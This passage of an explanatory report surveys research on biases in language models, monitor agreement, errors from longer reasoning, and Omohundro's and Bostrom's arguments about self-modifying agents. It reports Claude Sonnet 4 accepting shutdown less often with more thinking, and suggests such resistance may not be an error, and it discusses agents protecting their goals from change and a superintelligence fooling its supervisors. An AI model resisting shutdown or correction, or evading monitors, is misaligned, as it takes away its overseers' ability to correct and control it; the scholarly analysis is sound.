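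Models show shared biases when they judge one another. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers too generously, and that GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias towards themselves, so the more capable model was not the fairer judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also found that strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were highly susceptible to several biases.

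People tend to think they are less biased than others, a tendency called the bias blind spot. An AI judge that favours its own answers does not necessarily have this blind spot, because it might still describe itself as prone to this bias if asked. Researchers do not seem to have given language models a direct equivalent of the test used on people, so it is unclear whether more capable models have a larger blind spot.

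Using several monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three monitors are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 10 percent of the time. If all three are wrong about the same cases, the vote is still wrong 20 percent of the time, and their agreement makes the result look more certain than it is. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of a shared tendency, in which model judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with its length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Averaging the ratings of more model judges would not remove that tendency if they all share it.

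A system can catch its own biases by using a check whose errors have a different source. Calculation is one such check. In the earlier choice between surgeons, the subtraction gives the same answer however the question is worded. Beliefs can be checked against outside data, as the models' confidence was checked against life tables in LifeEval. A model could also compare its answer with one it gives without the biasing information. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison to measure bias in single decisions. This is impossible with people because nobody can make a person forget a fact and decide again.

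These checks don't require an unbiased monitor, but something has to start them. The blind comparison works only if someone has decided which information should not matter. A calculation can go wrong if the model sets it up from a biased reading of the problem. For known biases, developers can build the checks in. A program could state every choice once as gains and once as losses, give each version to a fresh copy of the model, and flag any choice where the answers differ. It would catch a framing effect in the disease problem even if every copy was biased, although it could not determine which answer to keep. For a bias that nobody has identified, the model would have to detect a possible problem by itself, which 17 of the 20 models failed to do on the six tempting questions.

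## Errors that longer reasoning adds

A model that detects and corrects its biases could still make new mistakes while it reasons, and premise 5 requires that these stay small. Some of these mistakes are erratic, so the model's answer changes between attempts at the same question, and others are the same on every attempt.

### Scattered and consistent errors

Suppose the correct answer to a question is 100. One model answers 110 every time, and another answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both are off by 10 on every attempt, but the second model's average answer is exactly right, so all of its error comes from scatter. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these two parts of the error in language models with a standard formula:

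error = bias² + variance

"Bias" here has its statistical meaning, the part of the error that stays the same across attempts, while variance measures how much the answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so if the total error is 0.20 and the variance is 0.15, error-incoherence is 0.75. A human-like bias such as a framing effect would mostly appear as statistical bias, because it pushes every attempt in the same direction.

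A model can have high error-incoherence and still be the better model, as these invented figures show.

| Hypothetical case | Consistent part | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Large model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Large model, average of five attempts | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.38 |

Hägele and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models attempt tasks at least 30 times each. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On questions where the models reasoned for longer on average, a larger share of their error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts. Those questions were also harder, so for the science questions and software repairs the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same problem. Variance made up a substantially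 larger share of the error in the longer attempts, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger Qwen3 models did better on general-knowledge questions at every level of difficulty, and their errors were less incoherent on the easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although this trend is noisy. The consistent part of the error shrank faster with size there than the variance did. The same thing happened when the researchers trained small models from scratch to imitate a step-by-step method for minimising a mathematical function.

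If larger models also lost human-like biases faster than they lost random error, that would support the argument that better reasoning removes those biases. But most of these tasks were designed to test knowledge and skill, not to provoke human-like biases.

### Long attempts and large budgets

When Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This is compatible with the finding that longer reasoning goes with more incoherent errors, because that finding compares attempts made under the same budget. A model may reason for longer because it is stuck, and a larger budget can still help, just as students who are stuck on an exam question may benefit from extra time. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger budget helps because the model gets better at backtracking and correcting its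 errors.

The comparison of long and short attempts therefore doesn't show that thinking for longer makes a model erratic. Another explanation, from the LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, is that many questions may have a short plausible argument for only one or two answers, but a long one for almost any answer. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, regardless of the model.

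Ensembling, or averaging several attempts, lowered error-incoherence more predictably. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while the consistent part of the error did not change. In the table, averaging five attempts cuts the variance from 0.15 to 0.03 but leaves the other 0.05 unchanged. Averaging would therefore not remove a framing effect that every attempt shared. It's also impractical for a system that acts in the world, which usually can't undo one attempt before making the next.

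### From erratic errors to the risk of a wrong goal

The study takes its title from an essay by co-author Sohl-Dickstein (2023), who argued that people are intelligent but also a "hot mess" of inconsistent behaviour and changing objectives. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems' failures on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of an unintended goal.

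This conclusion goes well beyond the measurements. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that error-incoherence is only a ratio. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as almost entirely incoherent, and a rock would score as perfectly coherent. Neither score indicates whether the system could pursue a harmful goal. RobertM also argues that in most experiments, coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger. For Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

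The study's side accepted, in a reply to the post, that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated the implications. Sohl-Dickstein defended the approach by saying he trusts measured trends in the parts of the error more than thought experiments about superintelligent systems. He also thought that RobertM's imaginary system would be a much better one to have. He is probably right, but the reason is the system's tiny total error rather than the fact that most of that error is scatter.

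The larger gap in the argument is that nearly all of the scored tasks had a known right answer, which the models' training had presumably favoured. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that if developers trained a system towards a badly specified objective, the consistent part of its error would come to dominate as it became more capable. The agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is a small example of this. Varied behaviour can also serve a fixed purpose, as when a burglar tries a different window each night. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

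### Tasks on which longer thinking lowers accuracy

Stronger evidence against premise 5 comes from experiments that changed how long a model thought. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to find cases where accuracy falls as thinking gets longer. One method set the model a thinking budget. The other let the model decide how long to think, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. Only the first method can show that extra thinking lowered accuracy, because the second has the stuck-student problem.

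In the simplest task, the model had to count two fruits, an apple and an orange, in a prompt that also contained irrelevant statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with no thinking, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its thinking budget grew. With irrelevant Python code in place of the probabilities, its accuracy fell to about 80 percent. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell much further, from 70 to 30 percent with five distractions, but only when the model chose how long to reason. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 held steady on the probability version under set thinking budgets, and it improved with more thinking on the Python version.

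The models' written reasoning suggests this happened because they tried to use everything in the prompt. They considered the simple answer along the way, then went back to the distractions. Some also mistook easy questions for famous hard ones. One question mentioned the 50.7 percent chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it. Adding distractions to such questions tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, probably because the distractions made the famous problem harder to recognise.

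Longer thinking could also replace a good assumption with a worse one. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from details of their lives. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, but as Claude Opus 4 thought longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on weaker predictors such as sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, accuracy fell in the longest attempts, where models tried every arrangement and second-guessed their deductions. Results were mixed when the models were given set reasoning budgets.

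Accuracy did not fall with longer thinking on standard arithmetic tests. Because Gema and colleagues looked for failures, their results show that longer thinking can do harm but not how often it does. They did not measure whether the same models also lost a human-like bias as they thought longer, so it's unclear whether the new errors would outweigh any reduction in bias. They also did not compare the models with people on these tasks. Few people would miscount an apple and an orange, so that error probably has no human counterpart.

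As its thinking budget grew, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60 to 47 percent, while o3's share rose from 72 to 76 percent. The researchers scored acceptance as the desired answer, but Sonnet 4's change may not be an error. If a model has a preference to keep running, rejecting shutdown is not a mistake by its own standards, although Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real.

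Researchers disagree about why long reasoning fails. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an account by Wu and colleagues in which errors build up from step to step. If each step has a 99 percent chance of being right and no mistakes are corrected, a chain of 10 steps is right about 90 percent of the time and a chain of 100 steps about 37 percent. Very short reasoning leaves out steps that the problem needs, so accuracy first rises and then falls with length. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that accuracy often follows this pattern. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the failures to the limits of a model's attention instead.

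The best length also depends on the task. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped a model look beyond the literal meaning of a remark, but on some physics questions it led the model to abandon a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that moderate reasoning worked best on questions about what other people believe. Better training may prevent some of the harm. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that did not reliably benefit from longer reasoning until training rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer. Accuracy then rose with reasoning length, peaking at about 77 percent.

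### Tasks on which deliberation also hurts people

Some of the harm also occurs in people. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) used six tasks on which psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. It compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned in writing first. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Task | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
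|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a string of letters fits a hidden pattern | 87.5% correct | 64.4% correct |
| Recognising a face among similar ones | 64.0% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Learning labels that have exceptions | 2.9 rounds | 12.5 rounds |
| Spotting a contradiction (one of three sets) | 53.2% correct | 93.9% correct |
| Judging water levels in tilted glasses | 38% correct | 40% correct |
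| Choosing the best of four flats (easiest set) | 80% correct | 87% correct |

The labels task shows how reasoning can mislead people and models in the same way. A model had to learn which of two groups each of ten vehicles belonged to, with feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the group for eight of the ten, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. People who try to explain the groups look for a general rule and get the exceptions wrong. GPT-4o also seemed to follow the rule when it reasoned first, and it still got only about eight vehicles right after 15 rounds. It got all ten right by the second or third round when it answered directly. Firmly telling the models to match licence plates removed the disadvantage, so the problem was what they had been reasoning about.

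On the other three tasks, reasoning did not consistently hurt the models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between models and people. The human participants who struggled with contradictions had no training in logic, whereas models have read a great deal of it. People choosing a flat could not remember dozens of features, while a model can reread them. The lack of training and the limited memory were not caused by verbal reasoning itself.

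The study's largest gap may not be due entirely to reasoning, because it is between two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview was right on 57.7 percent of the letter strings, 36.3 points below GPT-4o, which answered directly and was right on 94.0 percent of the same ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did no worse on the letter strings when it reasoned. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and only o1-preview had reasoning training.

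### Arguing for a rewarded answer

Motivated reasoning means starting from a desired conclusion and looking for arguments that support it. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, showed that a model can learn to do this when training rewards only its answers. They trained versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to write out their thinking and then recommend one of two options. They rewarded one version for recommending a smaller payoff now over a larger one later, and another for the reverse. They trained a third to favour safe options, a fourth to favour risky ones, and a fifth to comply with harmful requests. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the training did not reward or penalise the thinking itself.

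Howe and Carroll then gave each version a set of written principles that called for the opposite choice. Over ten rounds of training, the models followed the principles less and less, and increasingly distorted them in their reasoning to fit the rewarded answer. In one example, the model was supposed to choose the greatest long-term benefit but recommended the immediate payoff, arguing partly that "I may not even need it in a year". A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. In 46 of 50 sampled cases, its rating was within one point of a researcher's.

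The preference for an immediate payoff might count as a value that the model had learned, but the claim that the principles supported it was false, so the reasoning added a factual error to the preference. The versions trained to be cautious and those trained to be bold both made this error, each producing arguments for their own habit. A model could defend a bias that human raters had rewarded in the same way. This goes further than the effect in small models, which gave more weight to the first-listed investment after writing out reasons, because here the training determined which conclusion the model would defend.

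Howe and Carroll's experiment has several limits. They ran each version once, on one small model, and trained it only on examples that conflicted with its later instructions. Their main prompt asked the model which answer it thought was right before asking it to work through the principles, which encourages it to justify an answer it has already chosen. A stricter prompt without that step made the models more obedient, but in most settings they still became less obedient with training. All five versions wrote out their thinking, so the experiment can't show whether they would have obeyed more without doing so.

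A model could write down exactly how it reached a conclusion and still have reasoned towards that conclusion from the start. This motivated reasoning is different from written reasoning that hides the real cause of an answer, so *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) looks for signs of motivated reasoning in a model's activations, before and after the model writes its reasoning.

### Emotional priming

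Longer thinking may also make a model easier to influence. Tak and colleagues report that thinking made models' choices more consistent but also made the models more responsive to emotional priming. They primed the models by prompting them to simulate an emotion and, separately, by adding a pattern associated with that emotion to their activations.

Without emotional priming, the thinking version of Qwen3-4B followed expected value when it chose between a gamble and a certain sum. When the prompt called for fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds. When the prompt called for anger, it gambled more, even when the gamble was worth less than the certain sum. Fear also tends to make people more cautious and anger bolder, so both shifts were in the same direction as in people, though often far more extreme. Changing the model's activations instead of the prompt had smaller effects,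 and the model still gambled more as the gamble improved.

The method used to induce an emotion can change the direction of its effect. Sadness makes people less averse to unknown odds. The model also became less averse to them when the researchers induced sadness by changing its activations, but it became slightly more averse when they used a prompt. By this report's definition, that increase is not a human-like bias.

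The prompted shifts may not be distortions of judgement. In an example from Tak and colleagues, the model calculates that it should gamble, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. The model has calculated correctly and then followed an instruction, so a model that reasons more carefully about what the user wants could become even more cautious. This explanation is harder to apply to the shifts caused by changing the model's activations, because the prompt gave the model no reason to act afraid.

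## Whether an advanced agent would rid itself of bias

If writing out reasons made a model in these experiments favour the first option, only its developers could retrain it to correct this bias. A more advanced agent might be able to change its own software, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro has argued that it would use this ability to make itself more rational.

### Omohundro's argument

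Omohundro (2008) made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* and meant it to apply to advanced AI systems of almost any design. The abstract in *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) defines a "drive" as a tendency that will be present unless explicitly counteracted, so he leaves room for designers to prevent it.

Omohundro starts from the premise that inconsistent choices waste resources by the agent's own standards. His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person could keep travelling in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off.

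Omohundro next argues that the agent can see the waste. A change to its own software affects everything it does afterwards, for better or worse, so it has a strong reason to study itself before changing anything. Markets and evolution put pressure only on faults that competitors are currently exploiting, whereas Omohundro expects a self-improving system to look for every fault that anyone could exploit.

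Finally, the agent can repair what it finds, and Omohundro thinks it will want to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". It would eventually update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and maximise expected utility. If he is right, three premises of the argument for removal would hold for such an agent: its biases would be errors by its own standards, it would detect them, and it would correct them.

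### The money pump

The usual argument for the first step is a thought experiment called a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 1 unit of money to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A and 100 units.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | 99 |
| 2 | C | B | 98 |
| 3 | B | A | 97 |

The agent has A again and is 3 units poorer, although it preferred what it received in every trade. Repeating the trades would cost it another 3 units.

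The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, points out that an agent can escape this version by looking ahead. If it knows that all three offers are coming, it can predict that it would accept the third. Accepting the second would therefore lead back to A. It prefers C to A, so it stops after the first trade, having paid 1 unit to exchange A for C.

Gustafsson then rearranges the offers so that looking ahead no longer helps. The agent again holds A, and a trader asks for 1 unit to go away. If the agent refuses, the trader will offer to swap B for A at no charge, and if it refuses that too, C for A, also at no charge. The agent predicts that it would accept C if offered it. When offered B, it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and would take B. So it is now choosing between paying 1 unit to keep A and ending up with B. If it prefers A to B by more than 1 unit,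 it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

An agent could still avoid the loss by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then keeping to that plan. Gustafsson rejects this solution because he thinks a choice should be guided only by the options still open. But an agent that can rewrite its own software may be able to bind itself to a plan. It would then stop losing units while keeping its circular preferences, so the need to avoid the loss does not always give an agent a reason to remove the bias.

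A framing effect can make an agent lose units in the same way. Suppose an agent facing the disease problem would pay 1 unit to swap the gamble for the certain programme when the wording mentions lives saved, and 1 unit to swap back when it mentions deaths. Someone who changes the wording between offers can leave the agent with the programme it started with and 2 units fewer. For framing effects this strong, the money pump is a good reason to think the agent has made an error by its own standards.

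Epistemic errors need not have this structure. Suppose an agent overestimates the value of every used car by 20 percent. It pays $11,000 for a car worth $10,000 and believes it has gained $1,000. Its beliefs and choices are consistent, so it would need evidence about car prices to discover the error. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, notes that real exploitation usually depends on false information or on the exploiter's better knowledge or greater power, and that consistent preferences protect against none of these.

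As with the circle of drinks, whether circular trades are a loss depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes. Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if a rational agent could care about the difference. But the money pump doesn't establish what a rational agent could care about, so we still have to judge that.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Omohundro cites a theorem that, as he describes it, shows that any agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it maximises expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no such theorem exists. The existing theorems derive expected utility theory from rules about preferences, such as transitivity, and do not involve losses. As Bales sets out the argument, someone must also show, separately for each rule, that breaking it leads to a guaranteed loss.

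Completeness is the most disputed rule. An agent breaks it by having a gap in its preferences, where it neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent can protect either a forest or a library and cannot rank them. If it were indifferent, making the library option slightly worse would lead it to choose the forest, but an agent with a gap would still have no preference.

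Such an agent could swap the forest for the library, and then give up the library and 1 unit to get the forest back. It would end up 1 unit worse off, although neither swap went against its preferences. Thornley argues that agents with gaps can avoid losses of this kind, for example by refusing anything worse than an option they have already given up. After trading away the forest, an agent following this rule would refuse to give up 1 unit to get it back, and would keep the library.

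Gustafsson argues against this solution in his book, published the year before. He regards the forest, once traded away, as a sunk cost that should not affect later choices. On his view, the agent has to be careful in advance and avoid any step that could lead to something worse but not to anything better. He then constructs a series of offers that exploits this caution. In the version below, the agent holds the forest, and charges of 1 or 2 units are too small to close the gap between the forest and the library.

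| Offer | Result of accepting | What the cautious agent would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forest, 1 unit poorer | Accept, because refusing could lead to the second offer's result and to nothing it prefers |
| 2 | Forest, 2 units poorer | Accept or refuse |
| 3 | Library | Accept, because refusing could lead to the fourth offer's result |
| 4 | Library, 1 unit poorer | Accept or refuse |

The agent accepts the first offer and pays 1 unit for a forest that it could have kept by refusing all four.

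The disagreement is about whether an agent may let past options affect its choices. Gustafsson has a reasonable argument that doing so is irrational, since the old option is gone. But Thornley's side looks stronger for predicting whether losses would force an advanced agent to fill the gaps in its preferences, because an agent that remembers what it gave up can avoid the loss whether or not doing so is rational. Bales is also interested in prediction, but he suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for that purpose.

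Other replies to the sceptics claim less than Omohundro did. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, treats the possibility of losses as a pressure on agents to become more consistent. Many agents could face this pressure without ever becoming perfectly consistent. johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, offers a theorem for a simplified world in which the current state and the agent's action fully determine the next state, and the agent's values concern only the final state. The result doesn't automatically carry over to a world with chance events.

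Continuity, another of the rules, lacks a full money-pump argument even in Gustafsson's book. An agent can break it by dreading one outcome so much that it would pay a penny to avoid any chance of it, however small. Each penny buys the agent a little safety, so this preference, though it looks extreme, gives it no guaranteed loss to discover.

Gaps in an agent's preferences also make some framing effects harmless to it. An agent that cannot rank the two programmes in the disease problem could choose according to the wording each time and still refuse to pay to swap one for the other. Nobody could take its money through repeated swaps, so it would have no reason under Omohundro's argument to remove the effect.

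### What the repair costs

Bales accepts that pressure to perform well will push advanced AI towards consistency, but he doubts that it will remove every exploitable preference. An inconsistency does an agent little harm if nobody exploits it, and exploiting it usually takes someone who knows about the preference, wants to take advantage of it and has the right goods to trade. Company boards survive in competitive markets even though majority voting can give them circular preferences. On a three-member board, if Alice ranks Z above X above Y, Bob ranks X above Y above Z, and Carol ranks Y above Z above X, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

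Consistency also takes resources that the agent could use for something else, such as learning more about financial markets. Suppose a repair takes 500 units of resources and the agent loses 3 units on each lap of the money pump. The repair is worthwhile only if it prevents at least 167 laps. Omohundro can answer that a repair lasts for the agent's whole future, which may be long. But maximising expected utility exactly takes an impractical amount of computation if the agent distinguishes the possible states of the world finely enough. The best policy may be to leave some errors in place, as in resource-rational analysis.

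Greater intelligence may even make consistency harder. Bales cites Stanovich's observation that many animals follow the rules of expected utility theory more closely than people do. This may be because a more intelligent agent notices more distinctions and forms preferences about them, so it has more preferences to keep consistent.

Fixing an inconsistency can also make things worse by the agent's own standards. Suppose a system that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is training its successor. It could make the successor consistent by having it prefer A to C. But the successor would then pay to swap C for A, which the original system considers worse. Reversing either of the other two preferences would create the same problem. Bales notes that this objection assumes the system cares about outcomes and not about who chooses them.

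His prediction is weaker than Omohundro's. He thinks advanced systems will probably come closer to maximising expected utility than they would without the threat of exploitation, especially in situations that arise often or where exploitation is a serious risk. If he is right, a very capable agent could still keep a bias that rarely comes up, does it little harm or is hard to exploit.

### Checking one's own judgement

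An agent looking for its own faults has to use the judgement it is checking. If it underestimates how often its first guesses are wrong, it will also underestimate the value of checking them. The same problem arises when a monitor shares the bias of the system it checks, but here the agent is about to change itself permanently.

An agent can detect losses from a money pump relatively easily, because it can count its units and see that it holds A again with 3 fewer. The agent that overvalues used cars would discover its mistake only by selling one or checking prices elsewhere.

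A faulty repair could also be worse than the bias. Omohundro warns that a subtle change to a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. Suppose a successful repair gains 10 units of value, while one that accidentally alters the goals loses 100. The repair is worth making only if the chance of an accident is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent, so a cautious agent might leave a known bias alone. An overconfident agent might estimate the chance at 2 percent when it is really 20 percent, and go ahead with a repair that loses 12 units on average.

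### Protecting final goals

The same concern for the future gives an agent a reason to protect its final goals. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, by accident or at an arsonist's suggestion. It would then work against what it had wanted, so the original agent has a strong reason to prevent the change. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a chess robot that would resist being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

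Omohundro describes exceptions, which he considers rare. If a goal takes up a lot of storage, a system might delete a part it expects never to need. A system might also accept a changed goal when refusing would be worse for the original one. For example, a system that has lost a war might agree to keep only some of its goals to avoid destruction.

Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with another exception, in which an agent would add a trait that looks like a human failing. Suppose an agent gives itself a desire for revenge, so that it will spend 10 units punishing anyone who steals 5. The punishment recovers nothing, but potential thieves who know about the desire may leave the agent alone. An agent could therefore have good reasons to make itself vengeful, though an observer who saw only the punishment might call the agent irrational.

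### Extra weight for identified victims

People often give more to save one named person than to save unnamed people. Suppose an AI agent with this tendency can pay either for an operation on a named child or for a programme that has a 60 percent chance of saving an unnamed child. Hospital records show that the operation works 30 percent of the time. The agent chooses the operation.

One possible cause is a mistaken estimate. The agent wants to save as many children as it can and counts every child equally, but the child's story has led it to believe that the operation works 90 percent of the time. Over 100 such choices, it would save about 30 children when it could have saved about 60. It would have failed by its own standards, and it would find the mistake if it compared its estimates with the records. An agent that could change itself would want to correct this, provided that the correction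 was safe enough and didn't take too many resources.

The other possible cause is a final value. The agent knows that the operation works 30 percent of the time, but it cares three times as much about saving someone it can identify. It therefore values the operation at 0.9 (0.3 × 3) and the programme at 0.6. Over 100 choices it again saves about 30 children when it could have saved about 60, but by its own measure it has achieved 90 and given up 60. If someone offered to remove the extra weight, the agent would predict that it would then choose the programme, and would count the change as a loss of 30. It would keep the weight even if psychologists called it a bias, unless someone could give it a reason to change the value.

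The agent might still need to refine this value, because the unnamed child has a name too. If the agent pays 1 unit to move its money from the programme to the operation and then learns that child's name, it will value the programme at 1.8 (0.6 × 3) and pay another unit to move the money back. It could have foreseen this, so it has a reason to decide more carefully who counts as identified, but no similar reason to count everyone equally.

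A tendency may also be part error and part value. Suppose the agent believes the operation works 60 percent of the time, and it gives the named child a weight of 1.5, so it again values the operation at 0.9. Correcting the estimate to 30 percent lowers this value to 0.45, and the agent switches to the programme. The extra weight remains, so the agent would still choose the operation over a programme with a similar chance of success.

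An agent that learned a bias from human text and feedback would have no label showing whether the bias was an estimate or a value. Omohundro expects that a system's builders may leave its goals implicit in an algorithm, and that the system will want to make them explicit before it changes itself. If it mistakenly wrote down an inflated estimate as a goal at that stage, it would then protect the mistake from correction.

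## The orthogonality thesis and whether better reasoning would change goals

Omohundro's agent would protect its final goals whatever they were, so it matters which goals a very intelligent agent could have to begin with. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He called this the orthogonality thesis, after the perpendicular axes of a graph, where a point's position along one axis doesn't limit its position along the other.

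### What the thesis claims

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This instrumental reasoning leaves out some of what people mean by being reasonable. Bostrom illustrates this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he has no false beliefs about either. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning.

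Some strange goals, including this one, produce inconsistent choices that better instrumental reasoning can detect. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) recounts the philosopher Sharon Street's discussion of Hortense, an imaginary woman with the same indifference, who books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on anaesthetic. Hortense knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and cancel unless she prevents it, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Like the hyperbolic discounter, she makes plans that she will not want to keep. The goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach, another of Bostrom's examples, creates no such conflict.

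Bostrom allows some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system could not hold a very complex goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls the thesis false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult. His restricted version is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

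Such an agent might be possible in principle but impossible to build, and even if someone could build it, ordinary training might never produce it. Bostrom claims only that the combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and adds that giving a superintelligent system (one far better than people at nearly everything) a chosen goal might be hard in practice. Armstrong also argues about what people could build, but accepts that the first advanced systems will come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has a strong form of the thesis, in which combining intelligence with a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of pursuing the goal. None of these claims implies that intelligence and goals will be uncorrelated in the systems people actually make, just as dogs' names and breeds are probably correlated even though owners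 can give any name to any breed.

### The arguments for it

Bostrom's main argument is that searching for good plans works the same way whatever their purpose. A route-finding program takes the destination as an input, and a better program finds a faster route whether the destination is a hospital or the scene of a planned burglary. He adds that people underestimate the range of possible minds because all the minds they know well are alike. The brains of the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are nearly identical compared with that range, even though the two people seem very different. An AI system need not care even about food and injury, as we would expect an evolved alien to.

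Armstrong starts from AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives about as well as any agent could. No computer could run AIXI, so he imagines asking a similar agent to design a smaller one that could exist in the real world and would serve the same goal. Someone who denies the orthogonality thesis has to say that for some goals even this designer would fail to produce such an agent, and that a human society with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive to succeed would fail too.

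Armstrong argues that developers of AI systems at about the human level could at least copy the goals that people have had, including those of saints and serial killers. The range widens if a program can pursue as a final goal something that people would pursue only as a means. For example, a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task without becoming less intelligent. A single program could contain both the threatened worker and a simple component that acts as the gunman by checking progress towards the goal.

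Some people expect intelligence above the human level to lead every system to the same few goals. Armstrong replies that if they were right, designers who knew about this tendency and wanted a different goal would have to fail however hard they tried. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions accurately. Someone could connect it to a human-level system with any goal, and that system could use the oracle to predict the result of each option and then choose the one that best served its goal. Together they would make a superintelligent agent with that goal.

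The oracle argument is persuasive because prediction is useful to anyone who can ask for it. But it assumes that developers could build an oracle that answers every question, whoever asks. Someone who thinks that great intelligence leads to morality could reply that such an oracle would refuse to help with an evil goal. In another of Armstrong's arguments, a committee of human-level systems supervises a superintelligent one. He concedes that this argument fails if the superintelligent system is clever enough to fool the committee.

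He also points out that great scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the murderer Ted Kaczynski. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (Dung, 2024) reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson draws the opposite lesson from history, because very few of the twentieth century's great scientists supported Nazi Germany. These examples can't settle how intelligence and morality are related even in people, since intelligent people also differ from others in education and circumstances. But the orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so a few brilliant, immoral people are stronger evidence for it than any number of kind scientists are against it.

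### Whether the thesis depends on Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that a belief cannot motivate anyone without a desire. Someone who believes the building they are in is on fire will leave only if they also want to live. If Hume was right, no discovery could by itself give an agent a new final goal, and the orthogonality thesis would be much easier to defend.

Many philosophers reject Hume's view, so Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true without it. An agent might have standing desires strong enough to override any motive that came from its beliefs. An agent might be highly intelligent, even a superb engineer, without ever forming the beliefs that would motivate it. Or builders might create a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to human beliefs and desires.

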